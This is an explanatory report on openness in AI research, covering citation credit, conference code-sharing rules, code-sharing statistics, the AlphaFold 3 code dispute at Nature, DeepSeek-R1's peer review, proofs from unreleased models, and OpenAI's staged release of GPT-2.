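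### Reports with thousands of contributors

More than 3,000 people at Google worked on Gemini, the company's main family of models, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The report lists its contributors in random order. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's newer family of open-weight models, lists contributors alphabetically. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, appears after more than 80 other names.

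Citation databases usually credit every named author with all of a paper's citations, so a contributor to a famous report can have an impressive total. If databases divided citations equally among authors, a report with 3,000 authors and 30,000 citations would give each author 10, while a paper with five authors and 100 citations would give each author 20. Meta's advertisements for research scientists ask for first-authored papers, but a random or alphabetical list has no meaningful first author. People who designed a central part of the model may have to explain their role in an interview or rely on colleagues to vouch for them.

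Reports on specialised models can credit individuals more clearly. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Mahvar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google model for medicine, names two technical leads and separates core contributors from the others. It also marks two people as joint first authors and one as last author, the usual place for a senior researcher. Its contributors can show an employer much more about what they did than most contributors to Gemini can.

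### Which releases are worth it for the citations

Researchers at a large lab who want citations may therefore do better with a side project than with the company's main model. They can write a paper with a few colleagues, put their own names first and share the code. Sharing the code does the company little harm if the paper already explains the method and the code reveals nothing about its products. The researchers may not need to share much, since Joshi and Croft found no significant link between the size of a repository and the citations its paper received, though their sample included only 337 papers with code.

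Giving away a small model can also cost a company little, particularly if the model serves a language or scientific field in which the company sells nothing. The reward can be large, as BERTimbau shows, but most released models attract far less attention. Researchers share weights much less often than code. At the five conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues studied, about 8,400 papers from 2025 had public code and about 3,700 had public weights, although some papers without public weights had no trained model to release.

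Releasing the weights of the company's best model, however, would hand it to competitors. A release would probably bring more citations, but none of these studies separates the effect of weights from that of code. A famous lab will get many citations from its paper and hosted model anyway, and the extra ones would be credited to hundreds or thousands of people. Few of them would gain enough to fight for the release, so a company that gives away its best model probably has reasons other than citations.

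## Conference rules on code and data

Researchers who have little to gain from extra citations still want conferences to accept their papers, so a conference that rejected every paper without code could put pressure on their employers to release it. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR encourage authors to share code and data but accept many papers without code.

### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

NeurIPS began a reproducibility programme in 2019 with a code policy, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. The checklist came from Joelle Pineau, a managing director of FAIR, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). Pineau therefore helped write rules that her own lab and other corporate labs would have to follow.

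Under the policy, NeurIPS would "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm. Authors could wait until the final version was due in October, five months after submission. Pineau and colleagues report that authors claimed to have provided code with about 40% of submissions, although reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those. Among accepted papers, 74.4% had code by the final version, up from less than half in 2018. ICML only encouraged authors to share code that year, but its figures were similar, at 36% of submissions and 67% of final versions, so the exact wording of the policy may not have mattered much.

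Some researchers objected that their data was confidential, such as medical records, and Pineau and colleagues suggested that they add results on a public dataset. Others pointed out that few people could afford to rerun the largest experiments even with the code, or that anyone who reuses code also copies its mistakes. Company researchers worried about software that contained intellectual property or depended on in-house libraries. Even so, researchers reported having code for most industry papers by the final version.

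However, company authors tended to add code only after NeurIPS had accepted the paper, and academics were more likely to share it overall. Waiting makes sense for a company because NeurIPS accepted only about a fifth of submissions, so clearing code for release with every submission would waste a lot of work, and some reviewers may work for competitors. But reviewers then judge many company papers without seeing the code. This did not obviously hurt the companies, whose papers had a higher acceptance rate than university papers. Papers with code did receive higher review scores, perhaps because stronger teams are more likely to have code ready.

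Reviewers often did not look at a paper's code when they had it. In a survey, they reported 5,298 cases in which a paper came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, the paper had no code and the reviewer would have liked some.

NeurIPS made the reproducibility checklist compulsory, but authors could answer "no" or "not applicable". They marked error bars as not applicable on 36% of submissions, even though 87% claimed to define their statistics clearly. About a third of reviewers found the answers useful. In the reproducibility challenge, teams from 73 institutions, including ten industrial labs, signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. Many participants were students doing a course project. A failed reproduction could embarrass a lab, but the challenge started after final versions were due, too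 late to keep the paper out of the conference.

### Whether the checklists worked

Sharing code became far more common over the decade, but checklists were probably not the main cause. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers that NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, published from 2014 to 2024. Among non-theoretical papers, the share with a link to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share using public datasets rose from 68% to 91%. The researchers checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model was right about code in 93% of them.

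Four of the conferences introduced checklists between 2019 and 2023, and ICLR added an optional statement in 2022. Coakley and colleagues chose seven things that help others reproduce a paper, including code, public data and a description of the hardware, and compared how fast each was spreading at each conference before and after the change. Of the 35 trends, 15 sped up, whereas about half would have done so by chance if the new rules had made no difference. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 4.9 points a year after it.

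This test could miss a real effect. Public datasets were already so common that their growth had to slow down, and ICML had used its checklist for only two of the years in the study. A one-time jump in a checklist's first year might not show up, because the test compares rates of growth. But authors were clearly sharing more code every year well before any of these conferences introduced a checklist.

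Hardware descriptions were the exception, spreading faster at all five conferences after the change. At NeurIPS, their growth rate rose from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. Authors can name the processors they used in one sentence, and doing so usually reveals little about a company's work. Checklists may work best for information that authors would willingly share but might not think to include.

### Company papers and university papers

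Older studies found that papers with company authors shared less code, which makes sense if code helps competitors. Coakley and colleagues found no overall gap in how well companies and universities documented their work. For every conference and year, they compared papers with at least one industry author to purely academic ones on each of the seven items. Academic papers did better in 177 comparisons and industry papers in 200, with one tie. Chance could explain this difference. Academic papers had the advantage until 2017, and industry papers have had it since 2018.

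Industry later took the lead in the count, but academic papers were ahead on sharing code at all five conferences in 2024. The count weights a description of the hardware the same as the code itself, and industry papers did better on items such as explaining how the researchers had divided their data between training and testing. The industry category is also broad, since it includes a university paper with a single co-author at Google.

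Industry's share of papers has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that this is connected to industry's lead. Companies may now keep their valuable work to themselves and submit only what they can safely share, so that their remaining papers resemble academic research. The idea is plausible, but the study did not test it. It also can't easily explain how the lead began, because industry papers moved ahead in 2018, before their share had started to fall.

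Industry's share could also have fallen by 45% without companies publishing any fewer papers, because the five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. A better test would compare the work companies submit with the work they hold back, but outsiders can't see the work held back.

### How many results others can reproduce

Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They did not rerun any experiments to get these figures. Instead, they took success rates from an earlier replication study, which had reproduced 86% of papers with public code and data but only 33% of papers with public data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only the data, so the calculation is:

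0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

The other 9% of papers used private data, and the calculation adds nothing for them.

The estimate for 2024 is weak because the replication study was small. The 86% comes from six successes in seven papers, and the 33% from five in fifteen. If one more of the seven had failed, the first rate would have been 71% and the 2024 estimate would have dropped to about 55%. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain.

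They also counted a paper as having open code if it gave a link, without checking where the link led. Hicsonmez and colleagues, who checked what each repository contained, found training or inference code for only 49% of the papers that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted in 2024. Their figure is below 69% partly because they included theoretical papers and left out AAAI and IJCAI, but dead links and empty repositories probably account for most of the difference. Some repositories had carried a notice for more than a year that the code was coming soon.

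If a quarter of the links in the larger study lead to no code, which would roughly reconcile the two figures, then 48% of papers in 2024 had both working code and public data, and 43% had only the data. The estimate then falls to about 55% even with the original success rates, and to just under half with the lower rate of 71% for papers with code.

### The fall in 2025

Coakley and colleagues' study stopped at 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues covered 2021 to 2025 and reported that sharing had started to decline. The table gives the share of accepted papers with each item in 2025 and at the conference's previous edition (2023 for ICCV, which takes place every two years, and 2024 for the others).

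| Conference | Training or inference code | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 51% → 49% | 47% → 36% | 21% → 17% |
| ICLR | 52% → 51% | 49% → 45% | 22% → 22% |
| ICML | 44% → 44% | 40% → 39% | 16% → 16% |
| CVPR | 46% → 44% | 43% → 39% | 29% → 26% |
| ICCV | 48% → 41% | 46% → 35% | 30% → 25% |

ICML and ICLR did not show the marked decline that Hicsonmez and colleagues describe at all five conferences. The clearer change is in training code, which became less common at all five, though only slightly at ICML. Theoretical papers do not explain this decline, because their share of the total fell.

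Some of the fall may be due to delays in posting code. The biggest drops were at ICCV and NeurIPS, which took place in October and December 2025. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation counts in January 2026, and if they checked the repositories at about the same time, authors at those two conferences had had only weeks or months to post their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues failed to download 41% of the repositories they tried from NeurIPS 2025, compared with 25% the year before. ICLR and ICML, which met in April and July, changed much less.

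The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found strong growth at NeurIPS and ICML in the years before 2024, and both found that ICLR had levelled off by 2022. Sharing has probably reached a plateau, with about half of accepted papers offering code that readers can find and download. A later check of the same papers will make it clearer whether a real decline began in 2025. Hicsonmez and colleagues did not separate company papers from university papers, so their figures can't show whether companies caused the fall.

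### What the conferences ask for now

NeurIPS still has the most detailed rules. NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers without review if they lack a checklist. Authors may answer "no" to the checklist question about open code and data if they give a reason in a sentence or two. Reviewers may not reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Authors must still give others some reasonable way to reproduce the work. For a new algorithm or model design, a full description may be enough.

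For a new model, authors must either give others a way to use it or explain how to rebuild it. NeurIPS accepts access to a hosted model, and a company may restrict that access, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results. The checklist does not specify how long the access has to last, so a company could satisfy the rule when it submits the paper and retire the model a year later.

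A lab that withholds the weights of a dangerous model can also cite the checklist, in which NeurIPS tells authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as usage guidelines, safety filters or limits on who gets access. Reviewers would find it hard to tell whether the lab was worried about safety or wanted to protect its business.

The rules are stricter about code that authors choose to submit. The NeurIPS guidelines call for training and evaluation code that is ideally self-contained. If the code needs software that isn't free, authors must explain why, and that software must not contain the algorithm the paper presents as new. This would stop a company from hiding its main idea in an in-house library and sharing only the code around it, though the company can avoid the rule by submitting no code.

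ICML's written policy puts more pressure on authors. It has told them since 2019, in the same words, that ICML will consider "easy availability of code" when it decides on papers, but reviewers can choose whether to look at the code. ICLR strongly encourages but does not require a paragraph on reproducibility, and suggests a link to anonymous code as one thing authors might mention there. IJCAI accepts that some code and data are proprietary, and in that case asks for a description good enough for others to reimplement the program.

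Hicsonmez and colleagues note that VLDB, a database conference, requires authors to submit code. They do not think machine learning conferences are ready to do the same, and propose that reviewers check training logs and rerun the calculation of the final scores. Companies could allow both checks without handing over the model or its training code, although the logs would list the training settings and the sizes of the model and dataset.

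### What a company loses by refusing

A company that refuses to share code may lose some goodwill among reviewers, but probably not much, because reviewers rarely use code to judge a paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues handled 74 submissions as senior reviewers for recent computer vision conferences, and only 16 came with code. Of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers, two mentioned the code, and only to thank the authors for the effort. Several reviewers of other papers asked when the authors planned to release their code, and apparently trusted the answer.

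A promise to release code later is therefore almost as useful to authors as the code itself. It can reassure reviewers before the decision, and none of these conferences is known to withdraw a paper if the code never appears. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that a reviewer open the link before the conference starts, and that the conference list only working links on its website. This would take little time and make broken promises visible, but it would not force anyone to share their code.

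A company gains little by keeping its code secret once a paper fully explains the method, and Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that a paper that doesn't explain its method has little scientific value. But most papers explain their methods only in part. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that code often contains crucial details that the paper leaves out, and a company may want to protect exactly those details.

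AI agents may weaken that protection, because they can write missing code from a paper's description. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a 2025 system called Paper2Code that replicated about 45% of the work on a public benchmark, and newer agents can probably do better. In July 2026, volunteers began using coding agents to test individual claims in ICML papers and publish the results. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit (*Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). That is enough for many small experiments but far too little to retrain a large language model, so the companies with the most expensive models are the least exposed to such checks.

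A company can appear open by sharing only part of its work. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, people in the field usually accept weights and inference code from a company, sometimes under a restrictive licence, but expect academics to share everything. With only the weights and inference code, outsiders can run the model and confirm its scores, but they can't find out whether the test questions were in the training data.

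This partial sharing seems to be growing. In counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues, 7% of the papers with code at the earlier conference editions in the table had inference code but no training code. In 2025 the figure was 17%, or 12% without NeurIPS, where the increase was largest. Some of those authors may have added training code later, and others had none to share because they only tested existing models. But a company that trained a new model can leave out the training code and data and still meet the NeurIPS rule. It can also withhold the weights if it gives researchers hosted access.

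## Journals, AlphaFold 3 and results from models nobody else can run

*Nature* has a stricter written rule on code than the machine learning conferences. Its policy, quoted in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024), requires authors to make their code and data "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications", whereas NeurIPS lets authors keep code private if they give a reason. But *Nature*'s editors can decide that a paper doesn't need all its code, and in May 2024 they published Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper without any code. The company released the code and weights six months later, after more than a thousand scientists had protested.

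### AlphaFold 3

The AlphaFold models predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind launched AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and let people download its code and weights. Outside researchers adapted them to design new proteins and to predict how proteins fit together. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, which makes it much more valuable commercially. DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that looks for new drugs.

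Roland Dunbrack, a professor at the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code, but never received it. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and then had no chance to review the revised version.

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that computers can't run, instead of code. DeepMind also opened a free web server for non-commercial use, with a limit of ten predictions a day, later raised to 20. Users could only choose small molecules from a fixed list and could not enter new drug candidates, so nobody outside the two companies could test one of the paper's central claims.

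Ten scientists, including Wankowicz, Beltrao and Dunbrack, sent a letter of protest to *Nature* on 14 May and collected signatures for it online. In the letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, they estimated that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and that even then the server's limits would make it hard to tell whether the copy matched the original. They thought the AlphaFold 3 paper disclosed about as much as a company would in an announcement on its own website. After more than 500 people signed, the companies announced on X that they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

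DeepMind released the code and weights on 11 November, six months and three days after the paper. Anyone could download the code, under a licence that forbids commercial use. To get the weights, applicants had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), a post to a mailing list at the University of California, San Francisco. *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that only universities, non-profit organisations, government bodies and similar institutions could use the weights. *Nature* then published a short notice, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), which linked to the inference code but mentioned no training code.

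The delay also limited independent testing. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict unpublished protein structures. Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that AlphaFold 3 was still available only through the web server during the 2024 contest.

### Nature's defence

Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said the journal allows exceptions to its code policy and considers many factors, including biosecurity. In such cases, the editors ask for alternatives such as pseudocode.

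Biosecurity was probably not DeepMind's main reason, however. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly told journalists that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice president of research, gave a commercial reason, telling a *Nature* reporter that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. Johnson points out that DeepMind had handled a model with acknowledged risks differently. When it published AlphaMissense, which assesses genetic mutations, in *Science* in 2023, it released the code but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses.

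In an editorial on 22 May, *Nature*'s editors argued more generally that private money pays for most of the world's research and that much of this work never appears in a peer-reviewed journal. They wanted companies to submit their work so that reviewers could examine it and other scientists could learn from it. If a journal insists on code, a company can publish a blog post instead, and readers may then get neither pseudocode nor peer review.

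The critics answered that *Nature* was applying a double standard. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that the journal expects academics to provide source code but had excused a company, and that this could lower standards across the field. Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist at Stanford, called the paper an advertisement. Kundaje accepted that companies may keep their products secret, but objected to counting such work as a peer-reviewed publication.

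The editors' argument is weaker because DeepMind had an option between releasing everything and publishing nothing. The November release gave academics the code and weights, but drug companies still could not use them, so Isomorphic kept much of its advantage. *Nature* could have asked for those terms in May. As James Fraser, who co-wrote the letter, told GEN, many companies want the journal's stamp of approval, which gives its editors some bargaining power. But DeepMind might have refused, since a release in May would have deprived Isomorphic of a six-month head start.

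The protest explains the release better than pressure from *Nature* does, because the promise came within days of the letter. *Nature* did not force the release, since it had already published the paper and had no obvious way to make DeepMind share more. Its policy still helped the protesters by giving them a written standard to cite. DeepMind may also have expected to lose its exclusive hold on the method, because AlQuraishi's group had already begun to rebuild the model from the pseudocode. The companies have not explained how much each factor mattered, or whether they had always planned an academic release.

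### Google's breast-screening model

*Nature* had been through a similar dispute in 2020 that ended differently. Researchers at Google Health and elsewhere had reported that their model for reading mammograms outperformed radiologists in some settings. They did not release the training code, saying it depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware.

In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, a 2020 reply in *Nature*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues wrote that nobody could reproduce the work from the text alone. They checked the original paper for six basic training settings, such as the learning rate, for each of the system's three networks. Of the 18 entries, 16 applied, and the paper left out eight of those and was unclear about one. Joelle Pineau, who had written the NeurIPS checklist, was among the critics.

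They suggested several things Google could share without its internal systems. It could publish the code even if outsiders couldn't run it, or add small artificial examples to show how the code processes data. If privacy rules prevented Google from sharing the scans, it could publish the model's prediction for each case alongside the correct answer, so others could check the statistics.

*Nature* printed a reply from Scott McKinney and six colleagues at Google Health on the next page. They supplied the missing settings in an addendum but kept the code and the model private. They argued that much of the code was already public, and that most of the rest handled data and Google's own computers, so it had little scientific value for outsiders. Regulators commonly treat software like the model as a medical device, and the team worried that people could misuse it if Google released it without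 regulatory oversight. They also worried that the weights might reveal information about the patients whose scans Google had used. McKinney and colleagues added that medical technology has to remain a "sustainable venture", which suggests that money played a part too.

Some of these are good reasons to withhold the weights, but they don't apply to the training code. Google's main argument for withholding the code was that a skilled team could work from the published description. The addendum weakens that argument, because the original description lacked half of the settings the critics looked for.

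The journal helped here by publishing comments and replies, which got the missing settings into print but not the code or the model. The AlphaFold critics may have done better because many biologists wanted to use AlphaFold 3 in their own work and were used to having AlphaFold 2. Google could also release AlphaFold 3 without worrying about patients' scans. Far fewer people could have used the mammogram model, since they would have needed scans and, to treat patients, regulatory approval.

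Code sharing is still uncommon in this field. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review of 371 studies, found that 17.5% shared any code, including those that offered it only on request. The figure was 15.8% for studies from 2017 to 2023, and the review's counts imply 19% for later studies.

### AlphaGenome and DeepSeek-R1

DeepMind handled AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how DNA changes affect gene activity, more openly than AlphaFold 3. In June 2025, it published a preprint and offered researchers free API access for non-commercial work. *AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025), the company's announcement, also said that it planned to release the model later. In January 2026, *Nature* published the paper, and DeepMind added links to the paper and the model to the announcement.

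AlphaGenome's code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to a copy of the terms in ScanCode LicenseDB, an online collection of software licences. The weights have separate terms, which forbid users from sharing them with commercial organisations. The training data came from public sources, which the *Nature* paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, lists in detail.

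Seven months before *Nature* published the AlphaGenome paper, DeepMind had therefore already promised to release the model. The journal may still have influenced when the model came out. DeepMind may also have made the promise partly because it expected reviewers to ask for code and remembered the protest over AlphaFold 3. But *Nature* clearly didn't have to persuade a reluctant company in public.

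DeepSeek clearly decided to release DeepSeek-R1 before *Nature* decided to publish the paper. The Chinese company released the reasoning model's weights in January 2025 along with a preprint. By the time *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version on 17 September, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

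Peer review led DeepSeek to give more detail about the kinds of training data it had used and about the model's safety. Asked about the suspicion that it had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, the company told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

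But DeepSeek did not publish the full training data. Its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, links only to samples. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, one critic, an AI governance researcher, called for mandatory structured documentation of data. The safety evaluation also appeared too late to affect the release, because the weights had been public for eight months.

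In all these cases, *Nature* was better at getting companies to explain their work than at getting them to release models. Reviewers can ask for a missing setting or a safety test, and the company loses little by answering. Releasing weights may conflict with the company's business plan, and *Nature*'s editors have shown that they will publish papers without the weights.

### Proofs from unreleased models

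The AlphaFold 3 paper made claims about the model's accuracy, and scientists wanted access to the model partly because they had to run it to test those claims on new molecules. In 2026, companies began to publish important results that outsiders can check without using a model.

On 2 and 3 December, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano posted two papers, 261 pages in total, that prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every ordinary whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. Mathematicians measure the failure with the class group. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how large certain parts of these groups would be on average. The new proof shows that, for a family of systems called imaginary quadratic fields, the part connected with the number 5 has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians proved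 the matching result for 3 in 1971 but had not been able to prove the one for 5.

A team of AI agents found the proof using an internal version of Gemini 4 that isn't available to the public. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题*, the agents also wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and the proofs passed Lean's checks.

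A week earlier, Google had posted six other papers by the same system, Cogentic. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them gives a method for factoring whole numbers that improves on the best proven result, from 1992.

An internal model at Anthropic has also produced a major result. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could do this for n numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which gives a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

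For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, and extra overhead could easily cancel that out. The result matters because it overturns an assumption that other theorems relied on. Anthropic could publish it without giving competitors a useful product.

A reader can check these results without the models because a proof contains its own evidence. Each step has to follow from earlier steps or accepted assumptions, whether a person or a machine wrote it. For a proof written in Lean, a small program checks the steps automatically, and anyone with the proof's files can run it on an ordinary copy of Lean. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one described in the paper and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. 新智元 reports that the Cohen–Lenstra proofs use none. OpenAI also has a Lean proof for its November result on the Fourier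 transform, a calculation that splits a signal into frequencies. Andreas Maier described it in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026).

DeepMind had not released its Lean code for the Cohen–Lenstra proofs by early December, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Mathematicians can still check the arguments in the two papers by hand, although 261 pages will take them a long time. Faisal (2026) therefore overstates the problem in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* by writing that nobody outside the company could check the work yet. The Lean code would make checking much faster, and DeepMind could release it without giving anyone access to Gemini.

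A lab can therefore earn full scientific credit for a theorem while keeping the model secret. A reviewer who doubts a step can ask for a clearer explanation and doesn't need the weights. The people who signed the AlphaFold 3 letter could argue that DeepMind had not shown enough to support its claims, but nobody can argue that about a complete proof. Scientists may still want the model as a tool for their own problems, but journals and conferences have no rule that entitles them to it.

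### What outsiders still cannot repeat

Readers can check the proof to see whether the theorem is true, but the proof doesn't show how the model found it. Faisal reports that people contributed nothing to Google's six November papers beyond the initial prompt. Outsiders can't confirm this without the prompts and the system's records, and they can't repeat the search without the model. In the 3SUM case, two experts rewrote the proof before publishing it, so the paper alone doesn't show how good the model's version was.

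The cost is just as hard to judge, because a company can publish its successes and leave out its failures. The average cost of a result is the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If each attempt costs $1,000, a proof costs $10,000 on average when one attempt in ten succeeds, and $1 million when one in a thousand does. Readers would see the same proof in both cases, but the difference matters to a university that wants to know whether it could afford similar work, and to anyone judging how capable the model is.

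Releasing the model later would only partly solve this problem. If the company had trained the released version on newer data, that data might include the published proof. Researchers would need the version that produced the proof, with the same tools and a similar amount of computing power. Even then, they would learn little from a single successful run about how often the system fails.

A company could keep its model private and still disclose the prompts, the number of attempts, the total cost and what people contributed. DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* suggests that companies will sometimes provide such information. But Google posted its 2026 proofs in its own online repository, where it didn't have to answer a referee's questions before publishing.

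## Staged release, from GPT-2 to restricted access in 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full model because it feared misuse. It then released larger and larger versions over nine months, a method known as staged release. Many researchers objected, and two students published their own copy before OpenAI had finished. Companies still limit access to some models on safety grounds, but researchers' expectations influence that decision much less now than they did with GPT-2.

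### Nine months of GPT-2

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it can produce several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company released the paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

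OpenAI worried that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and release the model themselves, but it expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

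The February announcement gave no schedule for releasing the rest, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position to a staged release in May. The stages were:

| Month (2019) | Largest public model | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Large sets of sample texts from all four model sizes, to help people build detectors |
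| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

OpenAI also gave four American universities and institutes access to the larger models before releasing them to the public. In August, it reported that in a test by Cornell researchers, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing models.

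By contrast, OpenAI cited a later Cornell survey as a reason to release the full model. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter model's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's 6.72 and the full model's 6.91. Most of the improvement had come with the 774-million model, which was already public, and the remaining gap was small. Cornell could test the full model before its public release because OpenAI had given its partners private access.

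The public stages did show how people used the smaller models. Programmers built tools for completing code and correcting grammar. OpenAI watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and found some talk of misuse but almost no attempts at it. OpenAI's report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), attributes this talk, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the first announcement. Watching public forums would not reveal what a government or a skilled criminal group was doing, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

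Detecting the text was hard. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a useful system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by real people. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag only 990.

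OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). Tests had confirmed some of its concerns. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But other groups had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI wanted to complete its staged release as a test case for others. Its posts had never named a credibility score or a level of misuse that would have stopped the release, so it is hard to tell how much the decision depended on the research between stages and how much on other groups' releases.

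### What researchers objected to

Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, the day after the announcement, that most of the early reaction from academics was negative. These critics complained that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to get attention.

Critics had some basis for accusing OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they not publish before the announcement, a practice The Next Web called fairly normal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that some journalists had access to the full model while academics did not. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the company was concerned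 about impersonation and fake news.

In a post carried by Zeus News, Zachary Lipton, another machine learning researcher, accepted that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2 could be sincere but noted that the company had often used its blog to win wide attention for immature work. He also thought withholding the model would achieve little, because dozens of labs could have built something similar within a month or two.

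Howard replied to the academics that they judge a paper by its technical novelty, while the public cares about what a system can do. Showing that something is possible is often the hardest step, and GPT-2 had astonished everyone outside the field he showed it to. OpenAI had predicted in its charter, almost a year earlier, that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, so it did not invent the concern for this announcement. But it had something to gain from the attention. Its February and November posts both ended by inviting job applications from people who wanted to work on large models and think about their effects.

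Other critics said that outsiders could not check the work. Zhang (2019), in the Gradient article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, pointed out that people believed OpenAI's results because of its earlier open releases. If other labs copied the new policy without earning that trust first, nobody could tell whether their claims were true. Zhang also noted that OpenAI had not published comparisons with rival models such as Google's BERT, whose weights anyone could download.

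EFF was most concerned about the effect on other companies. Private labs already had reasons to keep their code and data secret, but the expectation of openness gave them a social reason to publish anyway. If a respected lab could ignore that expectation, others might decide they could too. Large companies became more closed in the following years. In Solaiman's chart of prominent systems, language models with fewer than 6 billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end, while the more powerful ones tended to be closed. This trend matched EFF's prediction, but larger models also cost more and had more commercial value, so companies might have closed them without OpenAI's example.

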